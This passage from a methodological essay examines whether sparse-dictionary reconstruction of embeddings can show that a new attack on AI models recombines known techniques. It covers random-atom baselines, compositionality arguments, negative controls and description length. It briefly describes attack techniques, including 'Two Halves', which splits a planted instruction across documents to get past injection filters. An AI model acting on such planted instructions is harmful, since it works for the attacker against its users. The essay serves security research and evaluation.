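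Merging near-duplicates reduces the overlap between atoms. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) removes it entirely by forcing all the atoms to be at right angles, which makes the coherence μ zero. The weights are then unambiguous, but real techniques overlap, so right-angled atoms may not correspond to any of them. Low coherence also doesn't show that atoms are meaningful, because randomly chosen atoms usually have it too, as *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) notes.

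### Approximate mixtures

All of these guarantees assume that the mixture reproduces the attack exactly. Tropp proves that exact sparse mixtures are vanishingly rare among all possible vectors, and real embeddings will almost always leave a residual. Bruckstein and colleagues explain that the guarantee then weakens from uniqueness to stability, so different mixtures may fit well, but their weights can't be too far apart.

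"Not too far" can still be far enough to change the ingredients. Suppose an attack has length 1, μ is 0.1, and a mixture of two atoms explains 98% of it. If *z* holds the weights of this mixture and *z*′ those of the sparsest mixture that leaves no more than 2% unexplained, the bound is

‖*z*′ − *z*‖² ≤ (4 × 0.02) / (1 − 0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.114

This is loose enough for a different atom to replace one with a weight of 0.23, since 0.23² + 0.23² is about 0.106.

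The best mixture can also change abruptly. If *k* is 1, the attack (0.71, 0.70, 0) counts as role play and (0.70, 0.71, 0) as disguised text. Rewording the description could easily cause a difference that small. The assessor can run the test on several paraphrases of the description and report only the ingredients that appear every time.

OMP can also miss the best mixture by choosing the wrong atom early. Suppose a dictionary contains role play, disguised text, and a storytelling atom at (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). For the attack (1, 1, 0), storytelling has the highest total in the first round, 1.33 against 1 for each of the others. With a limit of two atoms, OMP selects storytelling and one of the other two, which explains 90% of the attack, while role play and disguised text together would have explained all of it. A better mixture may therefore exist even when OMP gives a mediocre score.

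These problems are most serious when the dictionary lacks the right part. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which explains the internal structure of an image model in words, warns that listing the nearest concepts can mislead when none of them matches exactly. Its method balances accurate reconstruction against choosing concepts that make sense together. For attacks, the missing match is the most important case, because a new technique by definition has no matching part. A coherent list of known parts might then be more misleading than a strange one, because readers would be less likely to question it.

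Korznikov and colleagues tested whether methods that reconstruct data well also recover its true parts. They created 3,200 random parts and mixed about 20 at a time to make vectors of 100 numbers. They then ran four dictionary-learning methods on the mixtures, each set to the correct number of parts and sparsity. In the more realistic version, some parts occurred much more often than others. All four methods explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true parts and the best recovered 43%. The recovered parts were mostly the common ones. Dictionaries with random directions also score surprisingly well on real data. A dictionary learned from published attacks could likewise score well while missing most of the rare techniques.

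### Three claims that a good score can seem to support

A score of 98% for a later attack comes closest to supporting the claim that the attack can be described in old terms. More evidence is needed to show that it was built from old parts, or that a defence against those parts will stop it.

| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| Old terms can express the description | The embedding captures what the description means, and nothing important is in the residual |
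| The attack was built from old parts | The description is complete, the atoms are real techniques and the right ones, and adding embeddings corresponds to combining techniques |
| A defence against the parts will stop the attack | The defence still works when the parts occur together, and the attack doesn't depend on anything else |

The premise about adding embeddings may not hold, because vectors have the same sum in any order, while applying techniques in a different order may change the result. For example, disguising an instruction and then dividing it can produce a different prompt from dividing it and then disguising each half, and a filter might catch only one of them. The weights in *z* show how much of each part is present, not how the parts fit together. An attack counts as a recombination only if the way of joining its parts was also known. Even a score of 100% with the right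 atoms can't establish that, so the assessor still needs the claim chart.

No published test seems to check whether adding embeddings corresponds to combining attack techniques. The AI Security Leaderboard would be a good place to try one, because its designers know which of the 67 primitives each composite contains. A researcher could write a description of each composite, run OMP on it with a dictionary of the primitives, and count how often OMP recovers the right ones. The descriptions would have to explain what each composite does without naming its primitives, because otherwise the test could give correct results just from matching words. Including composites that arrange the same primitives differently would show what the method can't distinguish.

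"Built from old parts" can also mean that the inventor started from those parts. The score is weak evidence for this, since somebody who had never read the earlier papers could have arrived at the same attack. Notes, drafts or an AI agent's log would be much better evidence.

The claim about defences depends on how the defences behave, which an embedding of the attack doesn't measure. Suppose a company has one filter that catches planted instructions in single documents and another that catches requests a user divides between messages. Two Halves gets past both, because the instruction is divided between documents and the user never types it. It would do so even if it were a perfect recombination. Explaining 98% of an attack also doesn't mean that a defence will block it 98% of the time.

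A defence can also stop an attack that no combination of known parts explains. If the company prevented the assistant from acting on any instruction in a document, Two Halves would fail whether or not it was new. To find out whether existing protections are enough, a defender has to run the attack against them.

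## Why a rich enough set of parts can rebuild anything

With enough atoms, a dictionary of attack techniques can rebuild a cake recipe as well as it rebuilds an attack, so a reconstruction score of 98% is weak evidence that an attack recombines known techniques. Suppose embeddings contain only two numbers, and the dictionary has role play at (1, 0) and disguised text at (0.6, 0.8). A cake recipe at (0.28, 0.96) equals 1.2 times disguised text minus 0.44 times role play, with no residual, even though the recipe uses neither technique. Any two atoms that don't lie on the same line through the origin can be scaled and added to reach every point in two dimensions.

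In *n* dimensions, *n* atoms can exactly rebuild every vector if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Randomly chosen atoms almost always are. Many embedding models give each text 768 numbers, and the Palo Alto Networks audit found 2,521 distinct attacks. A dictionary with one atom per attack would therefore almost certainly explain 100% of the embedding of any text on any subject.

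Forbidding negative weights doesn't prevent this once there are enough atoms. With a third atom, flattery at (−0.8, 0.6), the recipe becomes 0.94 times disguised text plus 0.35 times flattery. In *n* dimensions, *n* + 1 atoms can rebuild any vector without negative weights if they point in suitable directions.

Capping the number of atoms in a mixture is a better safeguard, because eight atoms can't span 768 dimensions. But the software selects those eight from a large dictionary, so it can still find a good fit by chance.

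### Choosing among random atoms

Research on data compression shows how good that fit can be. Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, studied a method called a sparse regression code. The sender and receiver share a dictionary of random atoms that have nothing to do with the data. The sender approximates the data by a weighted sum of a few atoms, with weights fixed in advance, and transmits only the list of atoms. For large codes, the average squared error comes close to

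σ²e^(−2*R*), where *R* = *k* ln(*M*) / *n*

Here σ² is the variance of the data, *n* is the number of dimensions, *k* is the number of atoms the sender chooses, and *M* is the number available for each choice. The explained variance is therefore 1 − e^(−2*R*). The proof covers any ergodic source of data, which roughly means one whose long-run averages converge. The data don't have to resemble the atoms.

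At each step, the method picks the atom that best matches the vector. In *n* dimensions, a random atom has a cosine similarity to any given vector of around 1/√*n* in size, positive or negative, while the best of *M* random atoms reaches about √(2 ln(*M*) / *n*). The share of the vector that one atom explains is the square of their cosine similarity, so the best atom explains about 2 ln(*M*) / *n*, compared with an average of 1/*n* for a random atom. When *M* is 512, the best atom explains about 12.5 times as much as the average. The sender then repeats this on the residual. After *k* rounds, the unexplained share is about (1 − 2 ln(*M*) / *n*)^*k*, which is at most e^(−2*R*), where *R* = *k* ln(*M*) / *n*.

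With eight choices among 512 atoms, *k* ln(*M*) is 8 × 6.24, or 49.9. In 768 dimensions *R* is 49.9 / 768 = 0.065, and the explained variance is 1 − e^(−0.13), or 12%.

| Dimensions | *R* | Explained by 8 random atoms | Choices needed to explain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.065 | 12% | 142 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 63% | 19 |
| 30 | 1.66 | 96% | 6 |

A score of 96% would therefore be impressive in 768 dimensions, but in 30 dimensions meaningless atoms would do as well.

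The amount of information in the list of atoms explains the difference. Picking one atom out of 512 takes 9 bits, so eight picks take 72 bits. In 30 dimensions that is 2.4 bits per coordinate, enough to record any vector roughly. The list can then identify an attack, as a serial number would, without showing what the attack is made of.

### How far the figures can be trusted

These figures rely on several simplifications. A sparse regression code makes each choice from its own group of atoms, so eight choices among 512 atoms each require 4,096 atoms in total. A dictionary of 512 atoms, split into eight groups of 64, would explain 8%, 49% and 89% in the three cases.

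The formula also holds only in the limit of very large codes. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes* (Reeves and Venkataramanan, 2026) provides predictions for codes of ordinary size. With 512 atoms per choice and only positive weights, its formula gives 9%, 51% and 88%. The analysis applies to any vector but assumes that the atoms are random and independent of it.

Other simplifications make the figures too low. Orthogonal matching pursuit can pick from the whole dictionary and recalculates the weights in every round, so it should fit somewhat better than a code with separate groups and fixed weights.

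Software that finds the best of all possible mixtures reaches the same error as greedy selection, σ²e^(−2*R*), so greedy selection is not the reason the scores are high. Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda (2012) analysed such software in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, a companion paper with the same main title as the first. Their proof applies only when *R* is above about 0.8, which includes the case with 30 dimensions but not the other two, though they conjecture that the result holds for all values of *R*.

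Explained variance also rises with dictionary size, even when the atoms are all meaningless. The table shows this for eight choices in 100 dimensions.

| Random atoms per choice | Explained |
|---|---|
| 64 | 49% |
| 512 | 63% |
| 4,096 | 74% |
| 32,768 | 81% |

The rise is slow because *R* depends on the logarithm of *M*. Doubling the number of choices has the same effect as squaring the number of atoms per choice, so 16 choices among 512 would explain 86%. A generous limit on *k* therefore inflates reconstruction scores more than a large dictionary does. But dictionaries will grow as researchers publish more attacks. Reconstruction scores may therefore rise over time, just as nearest-neighbour distances fall, even if attackers reuse nothing.

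### The dimensions that the data fill

Embeddings can contain redundant numbers. A thousand thermometers in one room give a thousand readings, but the readings rise and fall together, so one number describes them nearly as well. Similarly, the embedding model assigns each attack description 768 numbers, but the descriptions may differ mainly in target, access, language, kind of disguise and a few other respects. If so, they might vary along only 30 or so directions.

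Whether this makes a good score easy to get depends on where the atoms lie. Random atoms scattered across all 768 dimensions would still explain only 12%, because most of each atom would point in directions where no attack lies. Eight atoms built from descriptions of attacks could explain about 96%, even if each were a meaningless mix of unrelated techniques, because they lie along the same 30 directions as the attacks.

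The gap between 90% for a dictionary of real techniques and 12% for scattered atoms might come entirely from the shared directions, so it doesn't show that the techniques are responsible. Random mixtures of earlier attacks would be a fairer comparison than scattered atoms, since they fill the same space.

### What random dictionaries explain in practice

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs of sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns a dictionary and a way of choosing atoms from it. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the true parts.

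Random atoms might have done about as well. Reeves and Venkataramanan's formula predicts about 75% for mixtures of 20 atoms from 3,200 random ones in 100 dimensions, though it assumes a step-by-step search, whereas an autoencoder picks all its atoms in one pass. A score of 71% is therefore little evidence that a dictionary contains the right parts.

In an easier version, every part occurred equally often. Three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, though one of them found only three of the 3,200 parts. The fourth design found 99.9% of the parts. It uses the same number of atoms for every vector, while the others can vary the number. Korznikov and colleagues think this stricter limit explains its success, which is a reason to apply the cap *k* to each attack, not just the average.

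They then trained autoencoders on the internal activity of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. With 160 atoms in use at a time, a fully trained autoencoder explained 0.85 of the variance, and one whose atoms had to stay near their random starting positions explained 0.79.

The small gap is less damning than it sounds because "near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so up to 36% of each atom's squared length could be learned (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). Two random vectors of this size typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so the atoms had plenty of room to adapt. A version with completely fixed random atoms scored 0.58, which is a better estimate of what meaningless atoms can explain and is still more than half.

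Being able to name the atoms is also weak evidence that they are real parts of an attack. Korznikov and colleagues had one language model describe what activated each atom and another use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for a fully trained autoencoder and 88% accurate for a version that stayed close to its random starting values. Some atoms in the partly random versions had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness or for measurements. An atom labelled "role play" could pass the same kind of test without being a real part of any attack.

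*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, November 2026) reports a result more favourable to learned dictionaries. The study used two sets of satellite data embeddings, AlphaEarth and Tessera, which describe small patches of the Earth's surface. It trained dictionaries of 1,024 atoms, using about 16 at a time, and these reconstructed the data better than random atoms or any of the several standard methods tested.

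| Data | Dimensions | Random atoms, predicted | Random atoms, measured | Trained atoms, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 73% | 78% | 97% |
| Tessera | 128 | 49% | 54% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 47% | 58% | 85% |

The predictions again come from Reeves and Venkataramanan's formula, with positive weights and the atoms split into equal groups, one for each choice. They are slightly low in all three cases, possibly because the autoencoders could choose from the whole dictionary. The theory of random atoms therefore seems a decent guide to real embeddings.

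The AlphaEarth result shows why a reconstruction score should be compared with a random baseline. Random atoms scored 78%, which would look respectable by itself. The trained dictionary scored 97% and left only about an eighth as much unexplained, so its atoms must match some real pattern in the data. Dictionary size mattered little after training, since going from 512 to 2,048 atoms changed the score by less than 0.01.

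Matching a pattern doesn't make an atom meaningful, though. Benson and colleagues checked whether each AlphaEarth atom corresponded to land types on existing maps, such as water or cropland. In one trained dictionary, 88% of the active atoms matched at most one of 20 groups of land types, but so did 89% of the random atoms, so the result is little evidence that each trained atom stands for a single thing. Most atoms of either kind matched no group, because each was active on so few patches.

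The embedding can also be meaningless. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of body scans from an untrained copy of BiomedParse, a medical image model. Depending on the settings, these autoencoders explained 59–92% of the variance, compared with 89–94% for embeddings from the trained model.

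The embeddings from the trained model and its untrained copy differed much more in usefulness. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best autoencoder for the trained model scored about 0.82 at recognising anatomy, while those for the untrained copy scored 0.61 to 0.65. Embeddings from a third model, DINOv3, were harder to reconstruct than BiomedParse's but slightly better for recognising anatomy. An embedding of attacks could likewise be easy to reconstruct but contain almost no information about how the attacks work.

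### The same problem in language

Descriptions in words or symbols have a similar problem. If a formal language for attacks includes an all-purpose element, such as "change the text in any way", it can by design express any attack.

Linguists and philosophers have argued over a closely related question, whether language is compositional, meaning that the meaning of a whole expression is a function of the meanings of its parts. "High wall" seems to fit this definition, but "high seas" doesn't, because the high seas are open, not tall. Zadrozny argued in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994) that the definition is formally empty, and proved that any language, with any meanings, can satisfy it.

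His proof replaces the meaning of each word with a table. The table for "high" contains the word's ordinary meaning, plus a row for everything it can combine with. The row for "wall" gives the meaning of "high wall", and the row for "seas" gives "open sea". The meaning of "high seas" is now a function of the meanings of its parts, but only because the table for "high" already contains it.

An attack analyst could do the same by defining role play as a list of everything it does in combination with other techniques. Whenever the known parts didn't explain an attack, the analyst would add an entry to the list. Every attack, including any future one, would then be a function of known parts.

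Kazmi and Pelletier wrote one of the two replies to Zadrozny that appeared in 1998. Lappin and Zadrozny describe and answer their objections in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. Kazmi and Pelletier objected that the tables aren't the meanings anyone set out to explain. They added that one could just as well let every expression stand for itself, which would also be compositional and would still let people work out the original meanings, but wouldn't be a theory of meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny answered that the tables contain the original meanings, whereas a bare list of expressions leaves someone else to supply them.

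Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, explained that a genuine counterexample needs two expressions with the same meaning, where replacing one with the other changes the meaning of a larger expression. For example, "John believes that..." may be true when followed by one sentence and false when followed by another that means the same. Zadrozny's tables remove such cases by giving the two sentences different meanings. Westerståhl objected that the only reason to do this was to save the principle. He pointed out that pairing each expression with its meaning would also work, because no two expressions would then share a meaning, but this is too trivial to teach us anything about language.

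Lappin and Zadrozny replied that any compositional theory has to separate expressions that behave differently. They thought Westerståhl was adding to the usual definition by requiring that expressions which seem to mean the same keep the same meaning. This is a fair point about the definition, but it implies that the definition rules nothing out without an extra requirement.

Westerståhl's kind of counterexample is useful for analyzing attacks. Suppose a dictionary treats two versions of role play as the same atom, but only one gets past a filter when an attacker combines each with the same disguise. Then the list of atoms doesn't determine what the attack does. The analyst could fix this by splitting the atom in two, but should have a reason besides the failure, such as evidence that the two versions already behaved differently on their own.

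### Restrictions that give the claim content

Zadrozny's remedy was to limit how parts can combine, which he illustrated with ordinary numerals. Suppose a numeral's value must be a fixed multiple of its first part, plus a fixed multiple of its second part, plus a constant. If the second part is always the last digit, one rule works for every number. For example, 437 splits into 43 and 7, and 10 × 43 + 7 = 437.

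If we split off the first digit instead, the numerals 11, 12 and 21 are enough to fix the rule as 10 times the first digit plus the rest. But for 123 this rule gives 10 × 1 + 23 = 33, so no rule of this kind works for all numbers. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial does either, although for any finite list of numbers, some polynomial will fit. Unlike a simple rule, which can fail on the next example, a flexible enough rule can therefore always be made to fit the examples already collected.

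A weighted sum of a few atoms is also a simple rule, which is why the reconstruction test can fail. But restricting the rule isn't enough if the analyst can still adjust everything else. Westerståhl discusses two other supposed proofs that compositionality is empty. In a theorem by Janssen, the theorist can choose how expressions divide into parts. In an argument by van Benthem, the theorist fixes the meanings of single words and accepts whatever meanings result for whole sentences. An analyst of attacks has similar freedom in deciding what counts as a part and how to describe the finished attack. A recombination claim has content only if the analyst fixes both of these, as well as the dictionary and the rule for combining atoms, before seeing the later attacks.

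The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is more informative about the world the more it rules out. He objected that no behaviour seemed able to count against Alfred Adler's psychology, which could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing the crime and the second by attempting the rescue.

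The claim that every later attack is a mixture of earlier ones can't be refuted if the analyst can add atoms, redefine them or use more of them whenever an attack doesn't fit. A better claim would be that eight atoms from a dictionary of 4,096, fixed on a stated date, will explain at least 90% of each later attack using positive weights. If the attacks fill 768 dimensions, this rules out almost all possible results, since random atoms would need more than a hundred per attack to do as well. If the attacks fill only 30 dimensions, it rules out very few. The claim should therefore state how much better the real atoms must do than meaningless ones in the same space.

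A test for recombination should also count the size of its dictionary of atoms, the parts used to rebuild attacks. Zadrozny's *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* proposes defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the compositionality principle. Giant tables do badly by this standard because they are at least as long as the list of meanings they replace. By the same reasoning, a dictionary is informative if a few dozen atoms account for thousands of attacks, but not if it gains an atom every time an attack fails to fit.

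Strict rules can also reject real recombinations. The value of 123 depends on its digits in a regular way, but the multiplier for the first digit depends on how many digits follow it, and polynomials can't count digits. Known techniques may likewise combine in a known way that a sum of embeddings can't express. A failed reconstruction therefore shows only that the attack isn't a weighted sum of those atoms, not that it is new.

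## Controls that allow a claim of recombination to fail

A test for recombination is only worth running if a new attack could fail it. Researchers check this with controls, which are runs of the same test on cases where they already know the result a sound test should give. A null model replaces the real parts with meaningless ones to show what score chance alone can produce. A negative control is an attack that people agree was new, so a sound test must not classify it as a recombination.

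A full test has seven steps:

1. Before seeing the attack, write down the dictionary, the rule for joining atoms, the number of atoms allowed and the pass mark.
2. Score the attack, along with some known recombinations that ought to pass.
3. Score the attack again with random atoms that have the same covariance as the earlier attacks, and with atoms made from unrelated text.
4. Score harmless prompts with the real atoms.
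5. Score negative controls, using only parts that predate each one.
6. Remove the alleged sources from the dictionary and score the attack again.
7. Compare the length of the description by parts with the length of a direct description.

### Fixing the test in advance

Most disputes start after an attack is public, so the assessor has usually read about it already. A colleague who hasn't can build the dictionary from papers published before the cut-off date and use older attacks to set the pass mark. The colleague should also fix the embedding model and the instructions for writing descriptions, since changing either could change the score as much as changing the atoms.

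*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science that uses generative AI, recommends running each negative control through the whole analysis, including any step that selects results. If an assessor tries five embedding models on an attack and keeps the highest score, they need to do the same for each control. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of wrongly classifying a new attack as a recombination. If those chances are independent, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time, but controls run on a single model would suggest an error rate of 10%.

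### Meaningless parts and harmless prompts

Covariance describes how much each number in a set of vectors varies and which numbers rise and fall together. A control can use random atoms with the same covariance as the earlier attacks, so that they lie mostly along the directions those attacks fill. In one comparison by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, a trained dictionary explained 85% of the variance, plain random atoms 43%, and random atoms with matched covariance 57%. Using plain random atoms as the control would have exaggerated the trained dictionary's lead by half, from 28 points to 42.

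Controls can also break. On a larger model, Llama-3-8B, one autoencoder design with covariance-matched atoms explained 0% of the variance, while another design explained 43% with the same kind of atoms. The first had presumably failed to train. A broken control makes the real atoms look better than they are, so a surprisingly low control score needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Drawing many random dictionaries also helps. With 99 of them, the real dictionary would have only a 1% chance of beating them all if it were no better than a random one.

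One control replaces the descriptions of attack techniques with descriptions of unrelated things, such as recipes or office procedures, which should match the originals in length and style. The resulting score shows how much of the original score any ordinary prose would produce. A second control keeps the dictionary of attack techniques but applies it to harmless prompts. If the dictionary explains 88% of a request to proofread a letter, a similar score for an attack is little evidence that the attack recombines known techniques. The assessor should leave out harmless prompts that really do use a listed technique, such as a language teacher's role play.

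### New attacks and missing sources

A negative control must be tested with a dictionary that contains only techniques known before the attack appeared. A modern dictionary has an atom for prompt injection, so it would easily rebuild the first prompt injection attack, and the result would not show whether the test works. Ideally, the models that write and embed the descriptions should also predate the attack, although old enough models may be hard to find.

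There may be only a dozen attacks that most researchers accept as new. Even if the test classifies none of them as a recombination, its true error rate on such attacks could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

Another control is to remove the alleged sources, which can be done without finding famous attacks. Suppose a critic argues that Two Halves, the attack in the worked claim chart, is just Paper A plus Paper B. The assessor deletes the atoms that come from those papers and reruns the software's selection. If the score drops from 90% to 60%, the reconstruction relied on those atoms. If it only drops to 89%, other atoms do nearly as well, and the critic's list of sources is one of several that fit.

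The drop can also be small when the critic is right. If ten other papers describe dividing text to get past a filter, deleting Paper B changes little. The assessor should delete every version of the technique and, for comparison, delete the same number of atoms at random.

### The audit of October 2026

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, applied very similar controls to software that automated research systems use to discard already published ideas. The audit did not cover attacks, but its design would suit them well.

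The team took 95 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference and had a language model rewrite each one as four new-looking proposals. The lightest disguise mostly changed "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest started from a different problem, renamed the method or left it unnamed, and dropped the specific numbers. Each check compared each of the 380 proposals with up to 20 papers, including its original, and should have rejected them all. The team then removed the original and ran the check again, which should have accepted the same proposals.

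The audit also needed ideas that were new when they were checked. A language model generated 3,000 ideas from recent papers. Another model searched these for ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier papers it compared them with. The team used 400 of the ideas it found. The main judging model's training ended in January, so it couldn't have included the later papers.

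The table shows five of the checks. The Si filter comes from an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues. AI Scientist and CoI-Agent are automated research systems. ARC's check only compares words. The auditors designed ClaimNov themselves.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Still rejected without the source | Later-published ideas rejected | *J* | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
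| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The scores in the last two columns both start with the share of disguised papers that the check rejected. *J* subtracts the share of later-published ideas it rejected, and Δ subtracts the share of disguised papers it still rejected after the source was removed. For ClaimNov, *J* is 96.6% − 1.5%, or about 0.95, and Δ is 96.6% − 4.7%, or about 0.92. A check that accepted everything would score zero on both, and so would one that rejected everything, even though it would catch every copy.

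Δ is the cleaner comparison because only the source changes, while *J* shows how the check handles different ideas. AI Scientist's check did much better on Δ than on *J*. One possible reason is that each later-published idea came with up to 400 earlier papers instead of 20, which gave the check more chances to find a false match.

The Si filter identified the correct source for 379 of the 380 disguised papers, but it would have rejected 359 of them even without that source. Similarly, a critic who correctly identifies an attack's predecessor may still be using a standard that no attack could meet.

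The auditors also tried a stricter version of ClaimNov, which rejected a proposal if any single paper seemed to establish its central claim. It caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 197 of them when the source was absent, along with 56.8% of the later-published ideas. More comparisons produce more false matches, as happens with a large archive.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues would also make a good control for recombination tests. They added one published contribution to each of 100 later-published ideas. A novelty check should still accept these ideas, and ClaimNov accepted 91 while CoI-Agent accepted 76. An assessor could similarly add familiar role play to the description of an attack agreed to be new, and see whether the test then classifies the whole attack as a recombination.

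### When the labels are wrong

The "new" labels in the audit were unreliable. Annotators compared each of 45 of the later-published ideas with 20 earlier abstracts and confirmed only 28 as new. Because the sample deliberately included doubtful cases, the auditors adjusted for that and estimate that about 60% of the 400 ideas were really new, so a good check should have rejected roughly 160.

A check that always agreed with the annotators would reject about 40% of the supposedly new ideas, so its *J* could be at most about 0.60, far below ClaimNov's 0.95. ClaimNov's false-alarm rate of 1.5%, and therefore its high *J*, may be partly due to leniency.

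Other results support this. ClaimNov rejected none of the 17 ideas that the annotators judged already done, and only 72 (17.7%) of 407 generated ideas that a language model had matched to a single earlier paper. It is very good at spotting disguised copies but seems to miss most unintentional overlap. The known recombinations in a test of attacks should therefore include ones that people actually built, as well as reworded old attacks.

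The hand check is itself fairly weak evidence. Only one person judged each idea, and experts often disagree about novelty.

### Counting the bits

A reconstruction can score higher because it uses more atoms, a larger dictionary or more precise weights. Description length measures all of these in bits. To send an attack's embedding to a colleague who already has the dictionary, you could send the numbers directly, or you could send the names of a few atoms, their weights and the part of the embedding they don't reconstruct. If the second message is shorter, the atoms have captured a real pattern in the attack.

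*An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) works out such a scheme for images and other signals. Naming *k* atoms out of *p* takes log₂ C(*p*, *k*) bits, where C(*p*, *k*) is the number of possible selections. For 8 atoms out of 512, that is about 57 bits, not counting the weights. The 72 bits for eight separate picks include the order of the atoms, which doesn't affect the sum. Stating the number of atoms would take another 9 bits if the test hadn't fixed it in advance. Allowing negative weights would add one bit per atom for the sign.

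Suppose the eight atoms explain 90% of an attack, each weight takes 7 bits, and both messages may omit at most 1% of the variance. For normally distributed data with equal variance in all *n* dimensions, an ideal code needs (*n*/2) log₂(*a*/*b*) bits to reduce the omitted share from *a* to *b*. The table compares embeddings that fill 30 dimensions with ones that fill 150.

| Part of the message | 30 dimensions | 150 dimensions |
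|---|---|---|
| Names of the 8 atoms | 57 | 57 |
| Weights | 56 | 56 |
| What is left over | 50 | 249 |
| **Total** | **163** | **362** |
| Direct description | 100 | 498 |

In 30 dimensions, describing the attack by its parts takes 63 bits more than sending it directly, despite the score of 90%. In 150 dimensions, with the same score, describing it by its parts saves 136 bits.

Description length also accounts for chance matches. Under the formula for random atoms in a sparse regression code, eight picks, each from 512 atoms, together shorten the leftover part of the message by 72 bits, whatever the number of dimensions. Naming those picks adds 72 bits, so meaningless atoms don't shorten the message overall.

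The calculation so far leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which can mislead. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) considers a dictionary with a separate atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. It reports that naming one atom and its weight would take 13,993 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the vector directly. But the paper's formula adds the 7 bits for the weight to the 1,999 for the name, which gives 2,006. Multiplying them gives 13,993. A dictionary that memorises every text therefore appears to save bits until we count those needed to describe the dictionary itself.

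Each atom is also a vector, and in the 150-dimensional example, sending one at the same precision as an attack takes 498 bits. A dictionary of 512 atoms that saves 136 bits per attack therefore reduces the total number of bits only after about 1,900 attacks. Adding an atom just to explain one attack that the other atoms explain poorly takes as many bits as describing that attack directly.

An experiment with handwritten digits suggests that this accounting can favour sensible parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had atoms that looked like pen strokes, while sparser ones had atoms that looked like whole digits from the data. For attacks, a stroke would correspond to a technique that many attacks share, and a whole digit to a stored copy of one attack.

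The totals still depend on choices such as the precision of the weights, which the assessor should fix along with everything else. They also measure the embedding, so an important element missing from the description adds nothing to them.

### Two results for the same score

In both of these invented examples, a new attack scores 90% with eight atoms from a dictionary of 512, and the pass mark is 85%. In the first example, the embeddings fill about 30 dimensions.

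| What the software rebuilt | Parts it could use | Average explained |
|---|---|---|
| **The new attack** | **Known techniques** | **90%** |
| Known recombinations | Known techniques | 91% |
| The new attack | Random atoms, same covariance | 88% |
| The new attack | Atoms from unrelated text | 84% |
| Harmless prompts | Known techniques | 86% |
| Negative controls | Techniques known before each one | 87% |
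| The new attack | Known techniques without the alleged sources | 89% |

The attack passes the test for recombination, but so do harmless prompts and attacks that everyone agrees were new. The attack also passes when random atoms replace the known techniques. The known techniques leave 10% of the attack unexplained and the random atoms leave 12%, so the known techniques explain only a sixth of what the random atoms miss. Deleting the alleged sources barely changes the result. These results don't show that the attack is new, because the test can't distinguish new attacks from old ones.

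In the second example, the embeddings fill about 150 dimensions.

| What the software rebuilt | Parts it could use | Average explained |
|---|---|---|
| **The new attack** | **Known techniques** | **90%** |
| Known recombinations | Known techniques | 92% |
| The new attack | Random atoms, same covariance | 41% |
| The new attack | Atoms from unrelated text | 24% |
| Harmless prompts | Known techniques | 33% |
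| Negative controls | Techniques known before each one | 58% |
| The new attack | Known techniques without the alleged sources | 62% |

A score of 90% is strong evidence here that known techniques can describe the attack. These techniques explain five-sixths of what random atoms leave unexplained, the score depends on the alleged sources, and the attack resembles the known recombinations much more than the negative controls. The assessor should still check that no individual negative control passed, since an average of 58% could include one at 90%. The claim chart must also show that the method of combining the parts was known.

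If the negative controls in the second table had averaged 89%, the claim of recombination would have failed despite the random atoms' low score. The dictionary would have been good at describing attacks in general, including new ones, so it couldn't have been used to decide which attacks are recombinations.

### Who chooses the negative controls

Testing a method for judging whether attacks are new requires negative controls, which are attacks that someone has already decided were new. A determined sceptic could reject every candidate, perhaps by arguing that prompt injection was only an old confusion between data and commands. The claim that all attacks are recombinations could then never fail. A supporter of the test could rig it less obviously by choosing new attacks on odd subjects, which would score badly for reasons unrelated to technique. Dropping a control after it passes, on the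 grounds that it "must have been a recombination after all", would also guarantee that the test never appeared to fail.

Despite this circularity, a test for recombination can start from clear cases, just as people used ice and boiling water, which they could already tell apart, to mark thermometer scales. This works only if the people who choose the cases haven't seen the scores. For *CONFIRM* (2026), which includes a benchmark for AI systems that analyse brain scans, the team assessed 544 candidate items without access to their results and excluded 55 as ambiguous or impossible to run. It also built 150 negative controls by putting deliberate flaws into the methods behind scientific claims, so it knew the correct answer for each one.

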